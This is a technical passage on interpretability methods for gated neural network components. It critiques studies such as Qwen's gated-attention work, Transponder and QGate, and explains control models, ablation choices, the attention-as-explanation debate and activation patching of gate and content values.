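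A gate pattern that follows one word is weaker evidence of learning than one that follows a context across many words. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, so the problem may be less severe in small transformers. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models.

Some of their randomised copies of the model had the weights from the start of training, while others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second kind resembled the trained model more closely, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. An untrained gate used as a control should therefore have random weights of the same size as the trained gate's. Otherwise its heatmap could look flat simply because its weights are small.

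In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The trainable parts had largely made up for the random ones. The rest of a transformer might also make up for a random gate, so it's worth training one model with a frozen random gate. If its loss is as low as the original's, the original gate's learned pattern probably contributes little to performance.

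### The Qwen gated-attention study

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, is the most extensive published comparison of trained gate variants. It covers over 30 variants of two kinds of model. One has 15 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.54 billion for each token, and was trained on 400 billion tokens in the main comparisons. The other has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on between 400 billion and 3.5 trillion tokens. Even the smaller one is far larger than most models in this literature.

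The researchers tried a sigmoid gate at five positions in the attention block of the 15-billion-parameter model. They measured the result by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens.

| Position of the gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| Queries | 5.981 |
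| Keys | 6.016 |
| Values | 5.820 |
| Each head's output | 5.761 |
| The block's final output | 6.017 |

The gate on each head's output performed best. It added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number in extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding 400 million in the feed-forward blocks gave 5.964. A version of the gate with one number per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792. Extra capacity therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement.

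Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the value and output matrices are both linear, so without a gate between them they collapse into a single linear map. A gate between them prevents this by adding a non-linearity, but a gate after the output matrix does not. The second is sparsity, meaning that the gate is close to zero most of the time and removes information irrelevant to the current token. They tested the second explanation with further variants.

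| Variant | Average gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 0.116 | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Same, one number per head | 0.172 | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Same, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values | 0.221 | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Input-independent gate | 0.335 | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Gate held above 0.5 | 0.653 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

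### Why a histogram couldn't support the sparsity claim

A histogram of the best model's gates would show an average of 0.116 and a cluster near zero. These low values could mean that the model shuts out most of what its heads produce, or that it made the heads' outputs larger and used the gate to shrink them again. The second explanation is partly right. The mean absolute value of the head outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the value in the model without gates.

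Holding the gate above 0.5 raised perplexity from 5.761 to 5.900, which removes about half of the gate's benefit. If the gate helped only by rescaling head outputs, perplexity would not have risen, because the model could have made those outputs smaller instead. A gate between 0.5 and 1 can still vary, but its highest value is at most twice its lowest, so it can't silence a head at one token and let it through at another. Training this variant therefore tests whether very low gates matter, which a histogram can't do.

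The variant is an imperfect control because halving the sigmoid's range also halves its slope, and the gate now equals 0.75 instead of 0.5 when its input is zero. Either change could affect training. A gate confined to values between 0 and 0.5 would have the same slope but could still approach zero, so it would help separate the effect of the smaller slope from the effect of keeping the gate away from zero.

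The input-independent gate multiplies each channel of each head by a learned number that is the same at every token. It achieved about 40% of the full gate's improvement, so the other 60% seems to depend on gates that respond to the input. Non-linearity can't explain the 40%, although Qiu and colleagues suggest it does, because multiplying a head's output by fixed numbers is a linear operation. The output matrix could absorb those numbers exactly, so the model without a gate can compute everything that this one can. The improvement must come from a change in the course of training, or from chance.

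The average gate value is a poor predictor of perplexity in these results. The input-independent gate averaged 0.335 and the gate held above 0.5 averaged 0.653, yet the models using them had almost the same perplexity.

The attention sink also supports the sparsity claim. Attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to something, which in many models is the first token. A gate near zero is another way for the head to contribute nothing. With the best gate, the share of attention going to the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. It stayed high when the gate couldn't go below 0.5. Qiu and colleagues write that sharing the gate between heads, or moving it to the values, doesn't reduce this share, but their figures show a reduction to about 30%.

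These comparisons don't show what the gate in any particular layer does. In the model without gates, the sink appears from about the sixth layer onwards, and the first token receives 83% of the attention in layer 21, compared with 4% in the gated model. But every variant changes the gates in all layers at once, so layer 21 could have lost its sink because of its own gate or because earlier gates changed its input. Training a model with gates in every layer except layer 21 would be a first step towards finding out which.

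The study also reports only one result per variant, without repeated seeds or error bars. This is a minor problem for the main finding, because the gate also lowered perplexity in the 1.7-billion-parameter models with different depths, amounts of data and learning rates. Those comparisons kept the parameter count equal by narrowing the feed-forward blocks. The input-independent gate and the gate held above 0.5 lack such support, so the gap of 0.017 between them is not reliable evidence of a difference.

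Production models have since adopted the gate, and Qiu and colleagues name Qwen3-Next as one of them in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper. Sebastian Raschka points out in *gated attention* that results from matched models don't guarantee the same benefit in every architecture. Two projects with smaller models show how much results can change.

### Transponder's "direct evidence"

*From Transformer to Transponder* presents its gate patterns as "direct evidence" that the model's components benefit from scaling that adapts to the context (in the introduction) and that this scaling learns "semantically meaningful control" (in the conclusion). The plots show the scalar gates of one 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, with one curve for each of several tokens from a single input sequence. The curves diverge at many layers, and the gates on the last linear map of each block rise with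 depth.

Diverging curves show that the gates vary by token, but the gates would vary even without training. Transponder computes each gate from two small matrices that start with random, non-zero entries, so different tokens already have different gates in the first training step. The gate values also rise with depth, but this may only keep later blocks' outputs in proportion to the growing residual stream. The researchers could have plotted the same curves for an untrained copy of the model and for other seeds, but they report neither.

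The claim about benefit does have evidence behind it, from the experiment with static gates. These are the perplexities on OpenWebText.

| | 60M | 130M | 250M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added gates | 26.56 | 19.27 | 17.28 |
| Static gates | 23.40 | 19.29 | 16.29 |
| Token-dependent gates | 22.50 | 17.45 | 14.93 |

Token-dependent gates performed best at every size, but the static gates' share of the improvement was 78% at 60 million parameters, zero at 130 million and 42% at 250 million. As in the Qwen study, the model could absorb static gates into its ordinary weights, because each one multiplies the output of a linear map. Static gates therefore don't let the model compute anything new, so most of the improvement at 60 million parameters must have come from better training, unless it was due to chance.

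Luck is hard to rule out because the paper reports no repeated seeds. It lists the perplexity of the ungated 130-million-parameter model on another dataset, C4, as 26.73 in one table and 26.07 in two others, without explaining the difference. Models with a single scalar gate on each whole block, the type in the constructed example, had perplexities of 62.91, 18.29 and 1,088 at the three sizes. But the paper's conclusion against whole-block gates is too broad, because the version with one gate per channel had lower perplexity than the ungated model at all three sizes (23.25, 18.91 and 16.14).

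The experiment with static gates supports the claim that context-dependent scaling helps, at least in these runs. The claim about meaning has no comparable support, because no experiment varied the meaning of the input and measured the gates.

### QGate's layer profile

*QGate* (2026) is an archive of models and results that one researcher published on Hugging Face without peer review. Most of the experiments add a gate to each head's output in a model with 124 million parameters, similar to the smallest GPT-2. The gate depends on the token's query and on the head's output, and it adds only 98,304 parameters. The researcher reports failures unusually openly, which makes the archive a good source on how fragile a gate's benefit can be.

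In the main comparison, with three seeds for each design, the gate lowered the loss from 4.471 to 4.390. An input-independent gate lowered it to 4.448, which is 28% of that improvement. But these results depend on the length of the learning-rate warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. These runs used 2,000 warmup steps out of 10,000. With 500 warmup steps, the gate raised the loss from 4.566 to 4.613.

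The result reversed more clearly with a stronger baseline, a heavily optimised version of the same kind of model. With five seeds per design, the loss was 3.278 without a gate, 3.280 with a gate fixed at 0.5 and 3.308 with a learned gate. Nearly all of the increase came from making the gate learnable. The author considers this the best-powered experiment in the collection, although its original logs are not in the archive. The author tentatively concludes that a gate helps less when the baseline is already well designed, but acknowledges that this rests on three different codebases and could be a coincidence.

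In the experiment most relevant to heatmaps, the author replaced one setting of the gate with 12 learned numbers, one per layer, and reports that they formed a clear profile that was consistent across seeds. With 768 numbers, one for each dimension in each layer, the setting reportedly stayed near its starting value. The numbers appear to scale the gate's two inputs (the query and the head's output) and are probably not gate values themselves.

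The detailed results show a weaker contrast. With one number per layer and a starting value of 0.5, the scales ended between 0.38 and 0.56 for the query and between 0.41 and 0.65 for the head's output. Their averages, 0.45 and 0.51, were close to where they started. With 768 numbers, the average also barely moved, from 0.50 to 0.49 in one experiment and from 0.74 to 0.73 in another. But in the first of these, individual numbers ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, and the layer averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.57. The finer version therefore still varied by layer, but less than the version with one number per layer. The author can't tell whether this is because each of the many parameters receives too little gradient or because training was too short.

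A flat heatmap doesn't prove that the layers have the same needs, since a different parameterisation of the same gate might have revealed differences. Nor does a clear profile prove that the model benefits from it. The profile here was reproducible but brought no measurable improvement. The version with 12 numbers had a loss of 4.3890, compared with 4.3897 for the simple gate without them, and this difference is far smaller than the variation between seeds.

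Three seeds can also make a result look more precise than it is. The simple gate's loss averaged 4.390 over the first three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but 4.414 over three others, almost five standard deviations higher.

The archive's largest experiment, on a model with a billion parameters, leaves open whether training changed the gate's weights at all. The gated model did slightly better than the ungated one, but after training the gate's weights had about the same overall size as a fresh random draw. They may still have changed, since training can change the direction of weights without changing their size. The author lost the saved models and can no longer check. Saving the gate's starting weights and comparing them with the final ones would have settled the question, and doing so takes very little storage or compute in a small model.

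## Ablating the gate and the block it controls

Control models can show that a gate pattern is learned, but the trained model might make the same predictions without it. Ablation tests this directly by replacing a value inside the model, keeping the input the same, and measuring how much the output changes.

The value used to replace a gate determines what the ablation tests. Setting the gate to 0 removes everything the block adds at that token, so it tests whether the block matters. Fixing the gate at its average keeps the block and removes only the variation from token to token, so it tests whether that variation matters. The bright and dark cells of a heatmap show variation, but people often read them as evidence about whether the block matters.

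### Closing a gate or fixing its value

In the constructed example, the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3.00. Layer 4's feed-forward block would add 1.5 to this difference at "cabinet" if its gate were fully open. The gate is at 0.80, so the block adds 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.20. The table includes only this direct effect and leaves out later layers and the final normalisation.

| Layer 4's gate at "cabinet" (invented numbers) | Layer 4 adds | Logit difference | Change |
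|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, the actual value | 1.20 | 3.00 | – |
| 0.62, the average at nouns where a verb is due | 0.93 | 2.73 | −0.27 |
| 0.50, the average over ordinary text | 0.75 | 2.55 | −0.45 |
| 0, closed | 0 | 1.80 | −1.20 |

Closing the gate removes 40% of the logit difference, so the block matters on this prompt. Fixing the gate at its average value removes only 15%, because the block would still add 0.75 if row 4 of the heatmap were 0.50 throughout. Someone who only closed the gate might attribute the whole 1.20 to the bright cell, although the gate's above-average value accounts for only 0.45 of it.

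We can use the value of 0.62 to split that 0.45 further. Layer 4's gate is generally higher at nouns where a verb is due, which accounts for 0.18. The other 0.27 comes from something else about this prompt.

The two tests can give very different results. If layer 4's gate averaged 0.79 over ordinary text, fixing it at that value would raise the loss by 0.015, while closing it would still raise the loss by 1.20. GateSkip's gates, whose averages differ little between tokens, might show the same pattern when the model skips nothing.

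Shuffling the gates among the tokens also tests the effect of their variation. Suppose layer 4's gates at the five tokens are 0.42, 0.55, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.80. A shuffle keeps the average of 0.50 and the spread, but breaks the link between each gate and its token. Over many shuffles "cabinet" receives each value equally often, so the average logit difference is again 2.55. If the first token has an extreme gate value, it should keep that value, because moving the value to another token would disturb the model much more than the rest of the shuffle.

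Replacing one cell tests one value on one prompt. To support a claim about the layer's gating in general, the researcher has to replace the whole row on many prompts.

Setting a gate to 0 doesn't always close it. In Hegazy and colleagues' recurrent model, a gate of 1 keeps the old vector, so 1 is the closed position. In Knowles and colleagues' version of BERT, the gate multiplies both the residual stream and the latest layer's contribution, so setting it to 0 would delete everything the model had computed at that token.

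### Highway Networks

Researchers were ablating gates before transformers existed. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, studied highway networks, in which each layer computes

y = T(x) ⊙ H(x) + (1 − T(x)) ⊙ x

where x is the layer's input, H(x) is a transformed version of it, and T(x) is a sigmoid gate. When every gate in a layer is 0, the layer copies its input. They trained networks with 50 hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100). They then plotted the gates as heatmaps, with a row for each layer and a column for each of its 50 units.

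In the plots for the CIFAR-100 network, the gate biases rose with depth while the average gate values tended to fall, so a gate's parameters can be a misleading guide to its values. The averages can also mislead about single images, because most gates were active on average but only a few were active for any one image. This implies that different images use different gates.

Srivastava and colleagues then closed all the gates in one layer at a time and measured performance on the full training set. In the MNIST network, closing any one of the early layers raised the error significantly, but closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. They concluded that about 60% of the layers had not learned to contribute to the result. In the CIFAR-100 network, closing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably reduced performance.

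They attribute this contrast to the difficulty of the tasks. The gates' starting values are an unlikely explanation, since the CIFAR-100 gates started closer to 0 (about 0.02, compared with 0.12 for MNIST) and yet more of that network's layers mattered. The layers that mattered were also roughly the ones that changed their input. For a single example, most of the change in the layers' outputs took place in the first 15 layers for MNIST and the first 40 for CIFAR-100. (The shorter first report, *Highway Networks* (2015), put these figures at about 10 and 30.)

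The MNIST result doesn't show that all the idle layers could be removed at once. When a single layer is closed, other layers may compensate for it, an effect called self-repair, but they may be unable to when thirty are closed together.

Closing a layer's gates also doesn't show whether their variation between inputs matters. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the gating is important to the trained network's computation because the average gate values differ between classes of image, such as the digits 0 and 7. That difference doesn't establish that the variation affects the network's accuracy. To test this, they could have fixed every gate at its average over the training set and measured the accuracy again.

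### What to put in the gate's place

If a gate normally stays near 0.69, setting it to zero gives later layers a vector without that block's output. They have never received such a vector, and may work badly for that reason alone. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way that never occurred during training.

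Their example is a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without the information from that component, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. Only the loss of 0.69 measures the effect of the missing information.

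To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the original model's prediction on input x, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L measures the distance between the two predictions, and E averages over inputs. They call this optimal ablation. A constant carries no information about the input, so any further damage from using zero, the mean or a random value must come from spoofing.

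They compared these methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". They ablated each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn.

| Replacement | Average damage (loss) | Rank correlation with values from a matched sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Value from a random sentence | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
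| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, so most of a typical component's importance under zero ablation was spoofing. The last column compares each method with a replacement taken from the same sentence with different names, which disturbs the model less. Zero ablation's ranking of components by importance was the furthest from the ranking this replacement gives.

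Zero ablation can also make unimportant components look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut models down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components to maintain performance when using zero ablation. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

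Although the choice of replacement value matters, replacing a scalar gate is usually milder than replacing a block's whole output, because any positive value leaves the direction of the block's contribution unchanged.

| Replacement for a gate | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The block's contribution | Later layers receive unfamiliar vectors |
| Mean over ordinary text | All variation between tokens | The gate may never take this value |
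| Mean at the same position | Variation between texts, but not between positions | Too few texts at late positions |
| Value from another token or text | The link between the gate and its token | Noise, unless averaged over many draws |
| Optimal constant | All variation, at the lowest cost | It depends on the prompts used to find it |

If a gate is nearly always close to 0 or 1, its mean might be 0.5, a value it rarely takes. A vector gate can have the same problem even if each channel's mean is a common value for that channel. If one channel is always high when another is low, setting both to 0.5 produces a combination the model has never used.

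Position-matched mean ablation requires enough texts at every position. Li and Janson's sentences varied in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest sentence would have been that sentence's own value, and substituting it would have removed nothing. They pooled the later positions to avoid this. In their zero ablations, they left the first position unchanged because it held the same padding token in every sentence and can serve as an attention sink.

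Replacing a gate with resampled values gives the same average result as replacing it with its mean if the output depends linearly on the gate, as in the constructed example. Real models aren't linear, so a few random draws may degrade the output more than the mean does, and the researcher should report the spread across draws.

Fixing a gate at its mean can also shrink the block's total contribution. Suppose half the tokens have a gate of 0.8 and an ungated output of length 10, while the other half have a gate of 0.2 and an output of length 2. The block's contributions have an average length of 4.2. With every gate at 0.5, the average falls to 3.0, so some of the damage would come from the smaller contributions rather than from the gate no longer varying. A constant gate of 0.7 restores the average of 4.2.

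Optimal ablation deals with this in a different way. If the output is linear in the gate and L is the squared error in the logit difference, the best constant is

g\* = Σ cᵢ²gᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

where gᵢ is the gate at token i and cᵢ is how much the logit difference changes per unit of gate there. This is an average of the gates that gives more weight to tokens where the block has more influence. With gates of 0.80 and 0.40 and effects of 1.5 and 0.5 per unit, the optimal constant is 0.76, compared with a plain mean of 0.60. If even the best constant does substantial damage on new prompts, the gate's variation matters.

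### Why zero isn't neutral for a temperature

Lowering an attention temperature τ toward 0 concentrates each head's weight on the token with the highest score, rather than switching attention off. The formula fails at exactly 0 because it divides the scores by τ. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights approach 1, 0 and 0 as τ approaches 0, while a very high temperature gives each token about a third. In models that learn the inverse temperature, like Zhang and colleagues', a value of 0 produces equal weights.

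Equal attention weights aren't neutral either, because a head that normally attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing would start adding the average of all the tokens' value vectors. The value τ = 1 also isn't special in a trained model, since the size of the query weights can offset τ.

A better replacement is the layer's own typical temperature over ordinary text. Because temperatures act by division, the geometric mean is a sensible average. For temperatures of 0.5 and 2 it is 1, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25 and the harmonic mean is 0.8. Another option is the constant τ that leaves the layer's average attention entropy unchanged. This keeps attention as concentrated on average as before but removes the variation caused by τ. To test whether the attention block matters at all, the researcher should ablate its output and leave the temperature alone.

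### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, three papers tested a similar inference about attention weights, which also multiply content and often appear as heatmaps. The papers mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and produce a vector for each word. An attention layer then gave a classifier a weighted average of these vectors.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. They shuffled the weights on each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often small even when one word had a large weight. In a negative film review whose heatmap highlighted the word "waste", the median change was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost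 unchanged, and the difference was often close to the maximum possible.

However, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot on positive cases for a model that detected diabetes in hospital records, perhaps because a few words were decisive. Attention weights also agreed much better with other measures of importance in simple models that processed each word separately. In a recurrent network, the vector at one word can contain information about all the others, so moving weight to a different word may not remove the information the classifier needs.

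Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, because otherwise the weighted average would shrink to a size that never occurred in training. Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in their main model, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset.

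They then removed weights one at a time until the prediction changed. Removing the largest weights first took fewer removals than a random order, but was often inefficient. In 10 of the 16 models that used context, removing weights in order of gradient (how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight) took fewer removals for most documents.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that finding other attention weights with the same output shows only that the explanation isn't unique. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights freely for each text, whereas a model has to compute its attention weights for every text with the same trained parameters.

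Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether the tasks needed attention. They trained models with equal weights on all words and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with those of models that learned their weights. On two news tasks, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Shuffling the weights could hardly have hurt much there, so results on those tasks can't show whether attention explains predictions in general. The gap was larger on the diabetes task, where equal weights scored 0.706 and learned ones 0.775.

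In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word without context. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the recurrent model's learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models that made similar predictions with quite different weights, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. They concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible.

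The dispute continued with *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which proposed that researchers who want to know which input words matter should use methods designed to measure that. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

The equal-weights test suggests that researchers should check whether the task benefits from token-dependent gates before interpreting a shuffle that changes nothing. They could do this by retraining the model with static gates. If the task doesn't benefit, the null result is uninteresting. If it does, but shuffling one layer's gates changes nothing, the benefit probably comes from other layers, or several layers can substitute for one another.

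### Scaling a block up and down

Closing a gate tests only one alternative to its normal value. Scaling the block's output by several factors shows whether more of it would help or hurt. This also works in models without a gate on that block.

*TAPIOCA* (2026) applied this method to a layer whose removal improved a model. Lowering a factor on the layer's contribution from 1 to 0 raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 36.7% to 38.9%. Intermediate factors keep all the model's connections in place, so the paper uses them to argue that the gain comes from weakening the contribution and not from breaking the chain of layers. If a block like this had a gate, a bright cell would mark a place where the gate passed a harmful update.

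In the preprint *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) applied the method to every feed-forward block in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to find a fact in a text of about 8,000 tokens. The question used the same words as the fact in the literal version of the task and mostly different words in the semantic version. Yang multiplied one block's output at a time by factors from 0 to 2 and measured the correct answer's logit minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The results at 0 and 2 define three roles for the blocks.

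| Role | Block removed (factor 0) | Block doubled (factor 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worse | Better |
| Suppressor | Better | Worse |
| Calibrated | Worse | Worse |

The final feed-forward block was a suppressor in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. The size of a block's output relative to the residual stream didn't predict the block's role. A classifier using only that ratio had a balanced accuracy of 20%, below the 33% expected by chance.

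A local measure worked much better. Yang took the dot product of the block's output and the gradient of the answer's margin, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as the factor increases from 1. This slope was negative for 34 of 35 suppressors and positive for all 18 amplifiers. Some agreement is expected, because the roles are defined by the ends of the same curve. If the margin rises steadily as the factor goes from 0 to 2, the slope at 1 must be positive. For layer 4 in the constructed example, the slope is 1.20 if only direct effects count, so the block would be an amplifier.

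Yang also reports that 60 of 100 layers changed role between the literal and semantic tasks. This count appears to include layers that moved into or out of a category for weak or mixed effects. Twenty layers met a stricter criterion, in which reducing the block to a quarter of its strength clearly helped one task and clearly hurt the other. That is still too many to assign a layer a fixed role from one task.

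There is better evidence that the suppressors are real. Yang chose the three strongest suppressors using one set of natural questions and halved their outputs on another. The margin improved by 3.01 logits on average, compared with 0.13 for random layers. But on these questions, 9 of the largest model's 32 blocks didn't fit any of the three roles, because either removing or doubling them improved the margin.

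All these experiments test the block by changing the strength of its output, but none tests variation in a learned gate. A sigmoid gate also has a narrower range than Yang's factors. Layer 4's gate of 0.80 can rise only to 1, or 1.25 times its current value, so doubling the block's output would provide little evidence about the effect of any change the gate can make.

### A gate that amplifies everything

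In the constructed example, lowering layer 4's gate from 0.80 to 0.50 reduced the logit difference by 0.45. That shows an effect on agreement, but the gate might affect other predictions too. Suppose the researcher finds sentences in which the gate is also about 0.80 but the next word doesn't have to agree with anything. In those sentences, the logit difference between the correct word and a plausible wrong one averages 2.90, and lowering the gate to 0.50 reduces it by 0.43.

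The logit difference falls by a similar amount on both tasks, so the gate acts as a general amplifier, strengthening whatever the block writes at that token, whether or not it relates to agreement. Comparing the raw drops is reasonable here because the two tasks start from similar logit differences. If one started at 3 and the other at 10, the researcher would also need to compare the drops relative to those starting values.

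In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar lack of specificity in ungated models. For six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, they identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that seemed to matter most for each task, then set them to zero. For most tasks, this reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random heads and blocks. But zeroing a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing those identified for other tasks, or by 5.4 points more with a different method of identifying them. The sets overlapped heavily because many of the same feed-forward blocks appeared in all of them. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

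When Li and Subramani selected individual hidden units instead of whole blocks, each task depended much more on its own set. However, the units varied between examples, and typically only about 4% of those selected for an example were also selected in at least half of that task's examples. A scalar gate on a whole feed-forward block scales all its hidden units together, so it can't strengthen the units used for agreement without strengthening the rest.

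## Patching gate values between inputs

Ablation can show that a gate affects a prediction, but not that the gate carries the information used to make it. In the constructed example, lowering layer 4's gate weakens the preference for "are", and would do so even if the gate had the same value for plural and singular subjects. Activation patching can test whether the gate carries information about grammatical number. The researcher copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, and measures how far the output moves towards the first run's output.

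### Copying one value across

The method starts with a minimal pair of prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on both and saves its internal values. The researcher then reruns one prompt, replacing one value, such as layer 4's gate at "cabinet", with the value saved from the other prompt. The run that supplies the value is the source, and the run that receives it is the destination.

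Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in the logit difference (LD) by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_destination) / (LD_source − LD_destination)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source's. The fraction becomes unstable when the gap is small, so pairs that the model hardly distinguishes should be left out. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) kept only pairs that the model answered correctly with an absolute logit difference above 1. Researchers normally sweep over layers, positions and prompt pairs (*PatchLens*, 2026).

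Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that deal with Merkel or Biden, but misses any that establish that the answer is a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs. A gate with no patching effect may therefore still be necessary for the prediction.

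### Splitting the gate from its content

A gated block adds y = g·u, where g is the gate and u is the gated content. If y differs between the two runs, the difference could come from g, from u or from both. Write P for the plural run and S for the singular run. Adding and subtracting g_S·u_P gives

y_P − y_S = (g_P − g_S)·u_P + g_S·(u_P − u_S)

Adding and subtracting g_P·u_S instead gives

y_P − y_S = (g_P − g_S)·u_S + g_P·(u_P − u_S)

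Both are correct, but they credit the gate with different amounts. Their average treats the two runs alike:

Δy = Δg·ū + ḡ·Δu

Here Δ is the plural value minus the singular one, and a bar marks the average of the two. The first term is the gate's contribution and the second is the content's. The formula is exact, and for a vector gate it applies channel by channel.

In the constructed example, let u be layer 4's contribution to the logit difference at "cabinet" with the gate fully open. As before, u = +1.5 in the plural run, where g = 0.80 and the logit difference is +3.00. In the singular run, u = −1.5, g = 0.78 and the logit difference is −3.00, so the gap between the runs is 6.00. The table includes only direct effects, with later layers and the final normalisation's scale held fixed.

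| Value copied at "cabinet" (invented numbers) | Plural into singular: LD | Effect | Singular into plural: LD | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.00 | – | +3.00 | – |
| Gate | −3.03 | −0.5% | +2.97 | 0.5% |
| Content | −0.66 | 39.0% | +0.60 | 40.0% |
| Block's output (gate × content) | −0.63 | 39.5% | +0.63 | 39.5% |

Patching the gate moves the result by 0.03, or 0.5% of the gap. In the singular run, this shift is in the wrong direction, because a higher gate strengthens a block that favours "is". Patching the block's output moves the result by 2.37, or 39.5% of the gap, so the information about grammatical number is in the block's output rather than the gate. The remaining 60.5% of the gap comes from other parts of the model.

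The gate's share in the formula is zero here only because +1.5 and −1.5 average to zero. If the gates were 0.80 and 0.40, the share would still be zero, but patching them would move the result by 0.60. The researcher should therefore report the patches in both directions as well as the average.

In other cases, the gate can carry the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose the content u is +1.5 in both runs, while the gate g is 0.80 after a plural subject and 0.20 after a singular one. The block then adds 1.20 or 0.30, and the whole difference comes from the gate. Patching only the block's output can't distinguish this case from one in which the whole difference comes from the content, so the gate, the content and their product each need a separate patch.

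### Why both directions are needed

Patching can go in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising and noising. Denoising copies a value from the run with the behaviour of interest into the run without it, and tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the original value is necessary to maintain the behaviour. When a behaviour needs two components together, denoising either one alone doesn't restore it, but noising either one breaks it. When one of the two is enough, as with self-repair, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

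A gate and its content are close to the first case, because their product is near zero if either one is. Suppose the plural run has g = 0.9 and u = 2, and the singular run has g = 0.1 and u = 0. Copying only the plural gate into the singular run adds nothing to the product gu, and copying only the plural content adds 0.2, but copying both adds 1.8. Copying only the singular gate into the plural run removes 1.6, and copying only the singular content removes 1.8. Someone who used only denoising, which copies plural values into the singular run, would conclude that neither the gate nor the content mattered much.

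Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions measure different quantities. Noising gives the denoising effect plus an interaction, which captures how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

interaction = LD_P − LD_(S with P's value) − LD_(P with S's value) + LD_S

For layer 4's gate, the interaction is 3.00 + 3.03 − 2.97 − 3.00 = 0.06, which equals Δg·Δu. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero when the effects of the component and the rest of the model add. A gate multiplies its content, so here the interaction is zero only if the gate or the content is the same in both runs.

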